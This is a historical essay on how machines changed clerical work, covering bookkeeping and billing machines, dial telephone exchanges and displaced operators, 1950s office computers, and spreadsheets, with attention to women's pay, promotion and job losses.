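Byrne worked for the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, which began a much larger survey of office work in the autumn of 1930. One aim was to learn how machines were affecting women's employment. Investigators copied details of age, pay and service from personnel records and interviewed managers. By 1932 they had covered almost 43,000 women in seven cities who worked for banks, insurance companies, investment houses, publishers, public utilities, advertising agencies and mail-order firms.

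The Women's Bureau published its results for one city early, in *Women Office Workers in Philadelphia* (1932), which covers 6,057 women in 44 firms, more than a third of them in insurance. About 11 per cent of the women mainly operated machines other than typewriters. The investigators found 341 women on bookkeeping and billing machines and only 95 keeping books by hand, which they took as a sign of how far machines had displaced hand bookkeepers.

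That comparison is a poor measure of displacement because it does not show how many hand bookkeepers the firms had employed before, and it leaves out men, who had held many of these jobs. Some of the 341 sent out bills and may never have replaced a bookkeeper.

Managers told the investigators that they had discharged few people because of machines and had usually moved them to other work. They also repeatedly mentioned savings in labour, so the Bureau thought it almost certain that they had hired fewer new workers than they would have without the machines. The Philadelphia report does not give numbers for workers dismissed, moved or never hired. Managers had reason to play down dismissals, and the records of current staff could not include women who had already left.

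The Bureau knew it could learn little about unemployment from offices, so it left separate questionnaires at employment agencies. By then clerks were also losing their jobs because of the Depression, which made the effect of machines harder to isolate. Those who lost their jobs could have trouble finding new ones. Most Philadelphia employers preferred young recruits, and several would not hire anyone over 34 or 35.

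### What the British unions found

The Joint Consultative Council represented eight bodies, including unions of bank, insurance and government clerks and associations of women teachers. It wanted equal opportunities for women in offices and openly favoured strong unions. It reported that no bank had dismissed anyone because of machines. Women took over posts that men had held, and the banks moved the men to other work and kept them until they retired. Because unions had reason to publicise dismissals, this report is better evidence than the Philadelphia managers' statements.

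Some departments shrank sharply. In one insurance office, seven clerks did work that had occupied more than 50 clerks seven years earlier. The report does not say where the others went, though it notes that insurers generally used their existing staff.

On the London, Midland and Scottish Railway, about 100 young women with punched-card machines processed 300,000 traffic entries a month that male ledger clerks had previously handled. The Council found that the saving came from the difference between men's and women's pay. In telegraph offices, women with new equipment replaced some male clerks who earned £210 to £230 a year. Women clerks on the ordinary scale reached their maximum pay of 60 shillings a week, or £156 a year, at 31.

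The Council concluded that machines had increased the number of women in offices at the expense of men. The men who lost most were probably those who were never hired. A boy who might once have started in the ledger department now competed with girls whom employers could pay less for the rest of their careers. Among American telephone operators, by contrast, the harm fell on those already in the job.

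### Why women replaced male bookkeepers

The historian Sharon Hartman Strom argues that machines helped turn bookkeeping into women's work. As Hartmann summarises it, Strom's study of the years 1910 to 1950 gives equal weight to the machines and to the reorganisation of offices around them. Bookkeepers became mostly female, worked increasingly with machines, and had fewer chances to advance. In *Light Manufacturing*, Strom (1989) explains that employers chose women because women already did similar routine work in light industry, and because discrimination shut them out of most careers that might have drawn them away.

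Davies thinks machines merely made it easier for women to enter clerical work. Businesses needed more clerks than they could find among educated men, who could become managers or lawyers instead. The number of lawyers in the United States nearly tripled between 1870 and 1900, and almost all were men. Meanwhile, more girls than boys were finishing high school. Women also cost less. According to a suffrage newspaper, a New York merchant in the 1860s replaced a bookkeeper on $1,800 a year with a woman on $500, without using a bookkeeping machine.

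The timing supports Davies. Women made up less than 6 per cent of bookkeepers, cashiers and accountants in 1880, 29 per cent in 1900 and slightly more than half in 1930. Their share rose by more than a percentage point a year before 1900 and more slowly afterwards. The Women's Bureau dated the main push for office machines to the First World War, when men were scarce, so machines can't have caused the faster, earlier rise.

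These figures may understate the later change because they combine bookkeepers with accountants. Wootton and Kemmerer (1996), in *The Changing Genderization of Bookkeeping in the United States, 1870–1930*, argue that women took over bookkeeping partly because the two occupations separated. If men kept the accounting jobs, women's share of bookkeeping jobs rose faster than their share of the two occupations combined.

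Rashid has tried to measure how another office machine, the typewriter, affected women's participation in the labour force. She predicted how many typists each area would need from its mix of industries before typewriters were common and the national growth of typing in each industry. Where the predicted share of typists rose by one percentage point, women's participation rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points. She estimates that 1.7 million fewer American women would have been in the labour force in 1920 without the typewriter.

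But industries that hired many typists may have done so because their paperwork was growing, and without typewriters they might have hired women to write by hand. Rashid gets similar results using Canadian industries, but paperwork was probably growing in Canada too. She also compares counties by whether they had women's organisations before 1880, because such organisations gave the first typing courses. Counties that had them went on to have more female typists, as did states that adopted secondary schooling early. So training mattered even where the machine created the job.

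Schooling and paperwork better explain why so many women entered offices, while Strom's argument is more helpful for explaining which jobs they got and why so few moved on to better ones.

### Pay, skill and promotion

The Philadelphia survey allows a comparison between women who kept books by hand and women who used machines.

| Job | Median monthly pay | Pay band of the highest earner |
|---|---|---|
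| Supervisor | $151 | $300–350 |
| Hand bookkeeper or ledger clerk | $103 | $250–300 |
| Calculating-machine operator | $100 | $170–180 |
| Bookkeeping- or billing-machine operator | $98 | $150–160 |
| Tabulating or key-punch operator | $93 | $150–160 |
| Typist | $86 | $170–180 |

The typical bookkeeping-machine operator earned only 5 per cent less than the typical hand bookkeeper. The best-paid hand bookkeepers earned much more than any operator, though only two of the 95 made as much as $200 a month. Age may explain some of the gap, since pay rose steeply with age and, in Byrne's survey, 12 per cent of bookkeepers were 35 or over, compared with 4 per cent of machine operators.

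British figures also suggest that machine work paid reasonably well by the standards of women's office jobs. In a survey of London firms that the Council quotes, the average maximum pay for machine ledger posting was about 64 shillings a week, the same as for shorthand-typing and well above the 47 shillings for copy typing. The Council found that pay held up where unions were strong. Elsewhere, firms tended to hire teenage girls at low wages with little prospect of anything better.

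Cohn doubts that office work as a whole became less skilled. Adding machines reduced the need for people who could do sums for hours without a mistake, which he calls a modest loss. But many Victorian clerks had spent their days copying letters or ledger entries for piece rates, and typing required more skill than that. Average real pay for white-collar staff on the Great Western Railway more than doubled between 1870 and 1933. The share of jobs above entry level, leaving aside the nearly automatic first promotion for men, rose from 4 to 40 per cent. The picture at the Post Office was more mixed, and work in two of its financial departments probably became less skilled.

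Cohn's averages combine men with women and managers with clerks, and unions had pushed up railway pay. The Council reports that about 95 per cent of the 9,500 women working for Britain's railways were in the lowest grade. Many of the new higher-grade jobs at the Great Western must therefore have gone to men. Office work could become more skilled on average while the women who operated the machines had almost no chance of promotion.

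In the banks, some senior women who had gained their positions during the First World War were now operating machines beside new recruits. They kept their salaries but had less responsible work. Young women could learn to run the machines in six weeks, and the banks had no administrative posts open to them. Prospects were better in the civil service, where about one in seven women over 21 in the machine-operating grade won promotion in 1933–34.

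### Who decided how offices used the machines

Employers chose the machines, mostly to save money, and also decided what kind of job operating them would be. In 1928 the British Treasury declared that machine work belonged to the Writing Assistants, a low grade made up entirely of women and girls. Better-paid Clerical Officers had previously done some of that work, and their grade shrank. Manufacturers also had some influence, because they trained operators and supplied them to customers.

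Workers could sometimes influence how employers treated them when machines arrived. When one co-operative society brought in machines on a large scale, it began to replace adult male clerks with girls. Under pressure, it agreed to compensate any adult it displaced, and then found other work for all those it had planned to dismiss. A new rule that made staff retire at 65 probably helped by opening up vacancies. However, the society, which had once recruited mainly boys, now took boys and girls in about equal numbers.

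Women using the same machines could have very different jobs. Some insurance offices had women work on machines for half the day and do ordinary clerical work for the other half, which gave them a route to promotion. The Council wanted every employer to do this. It also asked for a shorter working day, because the machines had raised output. In one insurance company's separate machine department, girls started at 15 on £40 a year and worked from 9 to 5.30. Clerks at its head office started at 17 on £65 a year with free lunches, and worked an hour less.

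## Automatic telephone exchanges and the operators they replaced

An automatic telephone exchange did nearly all of a local operator's job, whereas an adding machine did only part of a clerk's. The changeover took a few minutes, and local newspapers nearly always reported it. Historians can therefore pinpoint when and where operators lost their work much more exactly than they can for bookkeepers or human computers.

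In 1920 about 140,000 people in the United States worked as telephone operators, most of them young women. The first operators had been men and boys. According to an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, a Boston company hired the first woman, Emma Nutt, in 1878. Other companies soon followed, because they considered women more polite, more patient and faster, and could pay them less.

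### What an operator did with a call

A caller in a city with several exchanges gave the operator an exchange name and a four-digit number. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how operators divided the work. An "A" operator saw a lamp light up, plugged a cord into the caller's line and took the request. On some switchboards she could complete a local call herself, but she usually passed it to a "B" operator, who found the right line and rang the telephone. At busy times an A operator connected 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a B operator connected 800 to 1,000, about one every four seconds.

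Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented the first automatic switch in 1889. He allegedly suspected the local operator, a competitor's wife, of diverting his calls. In the dial telephones that grew out of his system, each digit sent electrical pulses to the exchange. Dialling 4 sent four pulses, which raised an arm to the fourth row of contacts. The arm then swept along that row until it reached a free line to another switch, and the next digit moved that switch in the same way. The final two digits moved the last switch to the line for one particular telephone.

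| Step | With operators | With dial telephones |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the caller | The A operator saw a lamp | A switch found the caller's line |
| Taking the request | She listened for an exchange name and number | The caller dialled |
| Choosing a route | She picked a line to the right exchange | The first digits set the switches |
| Reaching the other telephone | The B operator found the line and rang it | The last digits set the switches, which rang it |
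| Timing and billing | The A operator wrote a ticket | Other workers took this over |
| Long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies | Specialist operators | Specialist operators |

Exchanges had names, but dials could send only numbers, so AT&T, which ran most American telephones, printed letters beside the numbers on the dial. Callers could then dial the first three characters of the exchange name. In doing so, they took over a little of the operator's mental work without pay, and some resented it.

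Operating a switchboard counts as cognitive labour because, although operators did the plugging by hand, the work consisted mainly of understanding a request, classifying it and choosing a route. It was narrower work than keeping accounts or making tables. Rules settled almost every choice, and a finished call left nothing behind except the billing ticket. Operators also had fewer possible employers than bookkeepers, who could work for any shop. In 1920 a trained operator had little choice beyond the local telephone company, since private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and large firms employed fewer than 6,000 people nationwide.

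### Why AT&T automated

A network of *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 100 subscribers have 4,950 and 45,000 have just over a billion. Calls did take more work in a large city, though these figures exaggerate the difficulty because most pairs of subscribers never called each other.

Suppose a town has 10,000 subscribers on one exchange, and each call needs one operator. A city has ten such exchanges, and its subscribers are equally likely to call anyone in the city. Nine in ten calls therefore go to a different exchange and need two operators, so the average call needs 1.9. The city has ten times as many subscribers as the town but needs 19 times as much work from operators.

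AT&T also worried about running out of operators. An official warned in 1930 that at the current rate of growth the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. AT&T partly caused the shortage by hiring from a very narrow group, which included no Black operators until after 1940.

Small independent companies in the countryside automated first. They could not easily provide an operator around the clock for a handful of calls, so even a crude switch helped them. AT&T already had fast and accurate operators, and when it tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found that the equipment neither saved much money nor gave better service. AT&T had also designed its bills, directories, telephone sets and numbering for a system in which an operator took each call, and it had to change all of these to automate.

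By 1917 the equipment had improved enough for AT&T's engineers to recommend it for large cities, where they expected it to reduce the number of operators by 70 to 80 per cent. The company opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of its system by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on an island off California, stayed in service until 1978.

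### Comparing cities and following women

To find out when each city switched to dial, Feigenbaum and Gross went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages and a list from AT&T's archives. In the version of their study published in 2024, they focus on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because larger cities switched one exchange at a time. Of the smaller cities, 261 had switched by 1940.

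They measured how young women's employment changed after a city switched, and compared this with the change over the same years in similarly sized cities that had not switched. The comparison would mislead if AT&T had automated mainly where women could easily find other work. But population was by far the best predictor of which cities switched, and young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch. Local managers' decisions also made the timing somewhat arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

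Following individual operators was harder, because so many married and changed their surnames between censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach historical records to them. If someone had attached both census entries to the same woman's page, the researchers could follow her across the decade.

They started with about 157,000 census entries for operators and linked about 27,500 of them, or 17 per cent, to the next census. For most of these women, they found several other working women from the same neighbourhood who were similar in age, race, marital status and whether they had children. Comparing the two groups let them separate the effect of losing switchboard work from other changes in the city.

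### Women who were already operators

In cities that kept manual exchanges, an operator was about 25 percentage points more likely than similar neighbours to be working as an operator ten years later. In cities that switched to dial, the gap was about 16 points. This reduction was greatest among women over 25.

| Age at the first census | Fall in the chance of still being an operator | Fall in the chance of having any job |
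|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 5 points | 3 to 4 points |
| 21–25 | 7 to 8 points | about 3 points |
| 26 and over | 12 to 14 points | about 7 points |

The falls in the last column are less certain for the two younger groups. Younger operators had less to lose from automation, because most would have left within ten years anyway. According to AT&T's memos, up to 40 per cent of operators left each year. Older women were more likely to have made a career of the job, and their experience was worth little to other employers.

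Among women who still had jobs, former operators in the dial cities were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Their occupations typically paid 5 or 6 per cent less than they could otherwise have expected. This estimate uses women's median earnings in each occupation in 1940, so it doesn't show what any particular operator earned. Few of them found other jobs with the telephone company or on private switchboards, and some moved to another city.

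A census every ten years also misses hardship that lasted a year or two. The Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities for a report published in 1933. A year after the changeover, the telephone company had re-employed 18 of them, and another 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops and eight in offices. Many had been unemployed in between and then earned less. In a later census, such women could look like women who had changed jobs easily.

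The use of family trees may also lead the study to understate some of the harm. People usually add their own ancestors to FamilySearch, so women who never had children are less likely to appear, and these may well have included many of the career operators who lost most. Feigenbaum and Gross give more weight to the kinds of women who are harder to link, but they can only use what the first census recorded, which couldn't show who would later have children. Their results are similar when they include only women whose marital status stayed the same, which makes a large bias less likely.

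### Young women who came later

When a city switched to automatic exchanges, the number of young operators fell immediately and permanently, by 50 to 80 per cent among the white American-born women Feigenbaum and Gross studied. Roughly one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 had once been an operator, so the switch took away a likely first job for many girls. Yet young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to work as those before them, and no more likely to stay at school or marry.

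The jobs they held did change. For every 1,000 young women with a job, the changeover had the following effects.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 | All 16–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −19 | −12 | −15 |
| Restaurant worker | +12 | +4 | +8 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +5 | +6 | +5 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Secretarial work paid about as well as operating a switchboard, but restaurant work paid less. Women in their early twenties therefore did about as well as before, while the youngest moved into occupations that paid about 2 per cent less on average. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), which summarises an earlier version of the study, puts the boundary between the two age groups at about 19.

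The finding that employment did not fall is less precise than it sounds. The changeover eliminated about 7 operator jobs for every 1,000 young women, including those without jobs. The estimated change in the number working is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is about 8 per 1,000 in either direction. By the usual statistical standard, Feigenbaum and Gross can't quite rule out that none of the lost jobs was replaced. The growth in restaurant and secretarial work makes that unlikely, because it was much larger than they would expect if would-be operators had simply spread across existing occupations.

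### Why other jobs grew

The new jobs for women did not come from cheaper or faster calls. Companies usually raised their rates when a city switched to dial, and the new equipment saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. The jobs did not come from repairing the switches either, because nearly all the technicians were men.

Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that young women had to accept lower wages to find work, but the census first collected wage data in 1940, and their estimates could not detect a change of up to 10 per cent. They also find no evidence that would-be operators pushed other groups out of secretarial or restaurant work.

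Feigenbaum and Gross's best evidence for reinstatement is that most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had never employed a secretary or typist before. For example, a doctor might have wanted a stenographer for years but been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff. This explanation is convincing for secretaries but weaker for restaurants, which took on more of the young women, because they find no similar spread of waitressing into new kinds of business.

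The recovery also depended on the local economy. It was weaker in manufacturing cities, where most employers hired men and had less use for young women in offices. In the cities that the early Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch to dial. Employers there were already cutting staff and could not easily take on women who would otherwise have become operators.

### Operators and the total demand for mental work

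The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) estimated that dial telephones reduced job openings for operators by about two-thirds. The following month, Science News published *Dial Telephones Add Almost Seventy Thousand to Jobless* (1932). The figure in that headline probably refers to jobs that would have existed if every exchange had remained manual. It can hardly refer to dismissals, because the telephone industry had 47,000 more operators in 1930 than in 1920.

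| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators on private switchboards | Young white American-born women as a share of the industry's operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 72% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | 69% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 59% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 28% |

The two groups together shrank by only 5 per cent during the 1930s, although the share of AT&T's telephones with dials nearly doubled. Americans were making many more calls, and long-distance calls still needed an operator. *Telephone Operators*, a page on the engineering history website ETHW, says that the number of AT&T operators peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. This is so far above the 1940 census figure that it may include people the census counted separately, but employment clearly kept growing for years after the first dial exchanges opened. Most of the entry-level jobs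 had gone by then, and the remaining operators handled harder calls and were usually older.

The comparison between cities provides less evidence about the total demand for mental work. For every 15 operator jobs that young women lost, they gained about five as typists and secretaries and eight in restaurants. Restaurant work is not mental work, so the changeover probably reduced how much mental work young women did in these cities, even though just as many had jobs. Clerical work was growing so fast across the country that the national total still rose.

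A comparison between cities also cannot detect a change that affected all of them equally. For instance, if dial telephones led national companies to hire more office staff everywhere, the cities that switched would look no different from the others.

### Who chose the dial

AT&T's engineers decided when automatic equipment was good enough, judging it mainly on speed, accuracy and cost. Managers of the regional companies then decided whether and when to install it in each exchange, and some doubted that it would be reliable or save money. State regulators had to approve any rate increase. Because they limited AT&T's profits to a percentage of its investment, buying expensive equipment gave the company a reason to ask for higher rates.

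The preparations usually took two or three years. With 40 per cent of its operators leaving each year, an exchange that stopped hiring would have lost 64 per cent of them in two years without dismissing anyone. But the switchboard had to be fully staffed until the day of the changeover, so companies had to hire replacements whose jobs would soon disappear. Some companies also asked local businesses to find work for the operators they were about to lay off.

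Operators had very little say in the switch to dial service. Cities where they had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940 than other cities of the same size. That could mean AT&T preferred machines to organised workers, but the link is weak in some of Feigenbaum and Gross's tests, and company-run unions had replaced the independent ones by the early 1920s. Solidarities' blog post *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators* argues that the telephone union of the 1930s and 1940s accepted new switching equipment as inevitable progress and never challenged management's right to use it against workers. "Never" may be too strong, since union representatives did argue against AT&T's executives at congressional hearings on operators' job losses in 1940, but by then most of AT&T's telephones already had dials.

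## Computers in offices, from payroll to spreadsheets

In 1954 General Electric began using a Univac to prepare a payroll in Louisville, Kentucky. It was the first American computer that a company had installed mainly for administrative work. Editors at the *Harvard Business Review* suggested that historians might one day date a second industrial revolution from that event. By 1958 American organisations had installed several thousand computers. In offices, the machines mostly did work that punched-card equipment had already been doing.

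An office computer took over one job at a time, perhaps payroll one year and customers' bills the next, whereas a dial exchange replaced a switchboard in a few minutes. This makes it harder to tell who lost work because of the computer.

### One payroll run

Suppose an employee earns $2.00 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, and has worked 44 hours this week. Her gross pay is $80 plus $12, or $92. After $14 in tax and $1 in union dues, she takes home $77. A large company had to calculate this every week for thousands of people.

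| Step | With punched cards | With a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the hours | Key-punch operators punched them onto cards | Key-punch operators still did this |
| Checking the entries | Other operators keyed them again | Other operators still did this |
| Putting the cards in order | A machine operator ran them through a sorter | Often the same, because early computers sorted slowly |
| Finding each person's pay rate | An operator merged the new cards with a permanent set | The computer read the rate from magnetic tape |
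| Working out the pay | A calculating punch did the sums, and an operator carried the cards to and from it | The computer followed a program |
| Printing the cheques | A tabulator | A printer attached to the computer |
| Planning the steps | Experienced operators wired the machines, often from memory | Analysts drew charts, and programmers wrote out every instruction |

Computers mainly eliminated the tasks of carrying cards between machines, rewiring the machines for each job, and doing the calculations that clerks still did by hand. Most of the new tasks are in the last row. A systems analyst worked out how the whole job should run and divided it into stages. A programmer planned each stage in detail, and a coder turned the plan into instructions for the machine. Companies soon gave programming and coding to the same person, because a good plan depended on knowing exactly what the machine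 could do.

Instructions for a computer had to be far more complete than instructions for a clerk. If somebody punched 444 hours instead of 44, a clerk would notice and ask, but a computer would calculate gross pay of $1,292 and print the cheque unless a programmer had thought to make it reject such a figure. General Electric's payroll program had 80,000 instructions and took 36 hours to run. The company found it cheaper to have three clerks sort the printed cheques than to use the computer's time.

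The savings could still be large. *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that one manufacturer had needed five days to prepare a payroll for 2,000 employees. With a computer it needed two days for 4,000, or 80 per cent less time per employee. These figures measure the time from start to finish rather than the amount of labour, and they leave out the months of programming beforehand.

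Key-punching increased because 1950s computers could not use a company's old paper records until someone had punched them onto cards. One insurance company spent $12 million preparing its files. At most installations, key-punch operators, nearly all of them women, outnumbered the programmers, analysts, machine operators and managers combined.

### Twenty offices and nine layoffs

Weinberg's team visited 20 offices that had been running large computers for at least a year by mid-1957. Each system sold for over $1 million. The offices belonged to some of the biggest American corporations and represented more than half of all the companies then using large computers for clerical work. Only one had previously done the work more or less by hand.

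In 18 of the offices, the team used personnel records to trace everyone in the units whose work moved to the computer, from six months before it arrived until a year afterwards.

| What had happened after 18 months | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same position | 1,498 | 53.3% |
| New position in the same unit | 552 | 19.7% |
| Moved to the computer department | 52 | 1.9% |
| Moved to another unit | 279 | 9.9% |
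| Quit | 328 | 11.7% |
| Retired or died | 42 | 1.5% |
| On leave | 35 | 1.2% |
| Dismissed | 13 | 0.5% |
| Laid off | 9 | 0.3% |

Only nine of the 2,808 people were laid off, yet the units ended up about 25 per cent smaller, a loss of roughly 700 posts. According to the table, 427 people left the company or went on leave, and another 331 moved to other units. The offices can have replaced only about 60 of these 758 people.

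Managers had plenty of time to arrange this, since almost three years passed on average between the first study of a computer and its normal use. Meanwhile offices stopped filling vacancies, paid overtime instead of recruiting, or took on temporary staff, particularly married women, whom they could let go later. Most promised that nobody would lose a job or take a pay cut. The directors of other firms were less open. In *Learning to Live With the Computer*, an article of advice for firms, a manufacturer reports that directors often answered, "No, don't tell anyone." The article recommends telling staff that there will be some redundancy, which will be absorbed as people change jobs or retire.

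The size of the offices also helped. They employed about 4,000 people on average, and only about one employee in twenty worked in the affected units. If 15 per cent of an office's staff left over 18 months, as they did in the affected units, an office of 4,000 would have 600 vacancies and only a few dozen people to place. This would have been much harder for a small firm, or for any firm in a recession. Weinberg warns that the study covered prosperous years, and that one of the companies did displace some workers at the end of 1958, after its business had shrunk.

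Those who stayed did fairly well. Nearly a third moved to a higher grade, though some would have been promoted anyway, and just over 1 per cent moved to a lower one. Employees aged 45 and over were more likely than younger ones to keep the same position, partly because seniority rules protected them. About 5 per cent of the supervisors ended up doing routine clerical or machine work. They kept their salaries, but probably lost some prestige.

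Very few of the people whose work the computer took over got the new jobs it created. The 20 offices had 915 people in their computer departments, not counting key-punch operators. More than 80 per cent came from inside the company, but only 52 came from the affected units. Companies typically chose men between 25 and 34 who had some college education and had worked in accounting or office procedures. They chose few women, and only six people aged 45 or over from the affected units. At one office the new work paid more than the old: a console operator, who ran the main machine, earned between $397 and $654 a month, while an operator of the older tabulating machines earned between $245 and $348.

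The main losers may have been people the offices never hired, as in the banks and insurance companies that brought in accounting machines before the war. Between the end of 1953 and the end of 1957, total employment at 17 of the offices grew by an average of 7 per cent, while clerical employment nationally grew by about 15 per cent. Weinberg takes this as a sign that computers slowed the growth of office jobs, but they can't have accounted for much of the gap of about 8 percentage points. Cutting a twentieth of the staff by a quarter reduces the total by little more than 1 per cent. The companies may have been growing more slowly for other reasons.

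### Why Ida Hoos counted so many lost posts

The sociologist Ida Hoos studied firms in the San Francisco area in the same years and came to a much gloomier conclusion. She interviewed people in offices that were bringing in computers, and later published a book, *Automation in the office* (1961). She reported that about five office jobs disappeared for every one the computer created.

Part of the difference is that Weinberg's best-known result concerns people, while Hoos's concerns jobs. A clerk who quits to get married and is not replaced counts as a voluntary departure in Weinberg's study and as a lost job in Hoos's. Hoos's count is better for judging a school-leaver's chances of finding office work, and Weinberg's is better for judging what happened to people already working in offices.

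But this does not explain everything, because the ratio in Weinberg's figures for posts is far from five to one. The affected units in 18 offices lost about 700 posts, while the computer departments of all 20 offices had 915. On these numbers, computers had created more jobs than they had removed.

Timing probably matters here. A company had to hire most of its programmers before the computer could do much, and many of them were preparing work that it would take over later. A count made after one year would therefore include most of the new posts but only some of the losses. It would also miss any vacancies that managers left unfilled in other parts of the office. But interviews are a weaker basis for a ratio than personnel records, since people may blame the computer for the loss of a post that would have gone anyway. Weinberg's figures are more reliable for the first year, while Hoos may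 have been more accurate about the tasks that computers took over in the long run.

Neither study could measure how much extra clerical work cheaper processing would bring. Eight of Weinberg's offices were already producing information they could not have afforded before. In February 1960 the United States had about 9.6 million clerical workers, roughly one worker in seven. By the end of 1979 it had 18 million, or 18 per cent of all workers, according to Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation*. The total had not fallen after two decades of office computers, but no one knows how many clerks the country would have needed without them.

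### The forecast about middle managers

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, two American professors of management, predicted in *Management in the 1980's*, a 1958 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, that middle managers would suffer more than the workers below them. Computers and mathematical methods would take planning away from these managers, just as industrial engineers had taken it away from factory workers. Top managers would bring decisions back to the centre. A few middle managers would rise to join them, and most of the others would be left with narrower, more closely programmed jobs of lower status.

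Richard Sprague, who sold computers, expected even more. In 1953 he told punched-card supervisors that a programmer could include upper management's decisions in a program by putting in all the possibilities. Companies had chosen payroll because it follows written rules and repeats every week, and programming it still took tens of thousands of instructions. Programming management's decisions would have been harder, because a manager deciding whether to keep an unreliable supplier has no such list of rules.

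In the offices Weinberg studied, administrative staff seldom had to switch to a different type of work. Ten years later, most companies were still using computers to automate separate routine tasks, and few had reorganised their management around them. American companies as a whole did not cut their administrative staff deeply between 1955 and 1995. Some large ones removed layers of managers in the 1980s and 1990s, about when Leavitt and Whisler had expected it, but those companies were also facing takeovers and foreign competition.

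The forecast covered managers' work as well as their numbers, so the lack of deep cuts doesn't refute all of it. Computers did give head offices more detailed reports. One of Weinberg's manufacturers began to produce a weekly figure for workers' efficiency on each job that carried incentive pay. A foreman whose superiors received that report had less freedom than before, even if his post was safe.

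### Who controlled the computer

Company executives often ordered computers before anybody knew what the machines would cost to run or how much they would save. They usually appointed a committee first to study whether to buy one. Its members spent months learning about computers and could expect good positions in the new department if they recommended a purchase. John Dearden, a sceptic who wrote about computers in business, thought such a committee would almost certainly recommend one. Salesmen tried to sell to the controller, who ran the company's accounts, because office managers had no power to buy.

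The clerks whose work would change had no comparable influence. Seven of Weinberg's 20 offices had unions, which bargained over the computer's effects but did not oppose the computer itself. One contract required the company to give 90 days' notice before moving more work to the computer. At a railway, the union won protection of pay and conditions for up to five years. At another office, union and management met 22 times to settle which of the new jobs the union would represent and what they would pay. None of these agreements gave clerks a say in what the computer would be used for.

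Consultants at first advised companies not to rely on their punched-card staff, whom they considered inflexible. But these men did well, because computers needed cards for input and they already knew the exceptions and pitfalls of each job. IBM, which dominated both the punched-card and computer businesses, began to call all its equipment "data processing" machines, so that a computer looked like the top model in a range customers already had. Punched-card supervisors adopted the name, and their national association became the Data Processing Management Association in 1962. Many of them ended up running computer departments.

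The head of a data processing department did not necessarily set its aims. In 1967 the consultant Richard Canning reported that data processing was usually at the fourth or fifth level of a company, somewhere below the controller, where the punched-card department had been. The machine operators gained pay and respect but lost some discretion. Experienced punched-card operators had designed procedures, but computer operators were not allowed to change the program.

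Women had the most experience with computers in the British civil service, but they did not gain control. In *Programmed Inequality*, the historian Mar Hicks (2017) describes how the government kept its machine operators in separate, low-paid grades made up almost entirely of women. When it introduced equal pay between 1955 and 1961, it left those grades out on the grounds that they contained no men whose pay the women's could be compared with. Hicks tells of one woman who in 1959 programmed and tested computers for a government department while training two men who had no experience with them. She then became an assistant below the two men, who were made managers.

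Hicks argues that senior officials saw computers as management tools, and so wanted them run by young men who might rise to the top. Many such men did not want the work or soon left it, and the government ran short of skilled staff. The shortage did not strengthen the women's position, because their employer decided which grades could lead to promotion.

### Spreadsheets and the bookkeeping clerk

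Until the late 1970s, an accountant who needed a calculation done by computer usually had to ask the data-processing department. VisiCalc, a personal-computer program released in 1979, let people do such calculations at their own desks. It showed a grid of boxes, called a spreadsheet after the large ruled sheets that accountants already used. Each box could hold a number or a formula that referred to other boxes.

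Suppose a shop's budget for the year has a column for each month, and the rent goes up from $1,000 to $1,100. On paper, somebody has to correct twelve rents and recalculate twelve monthly totals, four quarterly totals and one for the year. In an electronic spreadsheet, the user changes the rent once and the program recalculates all 17 totals immediately. Trying a third rent takes only seconds, so people tried many more combinations of figures than anyone would have paid a clerk to work out.

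The American radio programme *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained about 600,000 accountants. These figures fit the common account that spreadsheets destroyed one job and created a better one, by making recalculation easier and so increasing demand for financial analysis. But accounting packages also took over the recording of transactions, and changes in tax and regulation made work for accountants. A growing economy would have needed more of them in any case.

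The totals also don't show that clerks became accountants. Some probably did, but accounting jobs normally require a degree, and a 50-year-old clerk who had spent her career reconciling bank statements is unlikely to have made the move.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

The clerks who remained earned more on average, after adjusting for inflation. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares them with stock and inventory clerks, who also did a lot of routine work that computers could take over.

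| Occupation | Employment in 1980 | Employment in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of bookkeeping clerks fell 31 per cent, and their pay rose 39 per cent. The number of inventory clerks almost tripled, but their pay fell 13 per cent. Economists who look only at how much of a job a machine can do would expect similar outcomes for the two occupations.

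Autor and Thompson explain the difference by the tasks that computers left to each group of clerks. Computers took over the simpler part of the accounting clerk's job, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problems that needed specialised knowledge. For inventory clerks, they took over the harder part, such as calculating prices and compiling inventories, and left counting, weighing and stocking shelves.

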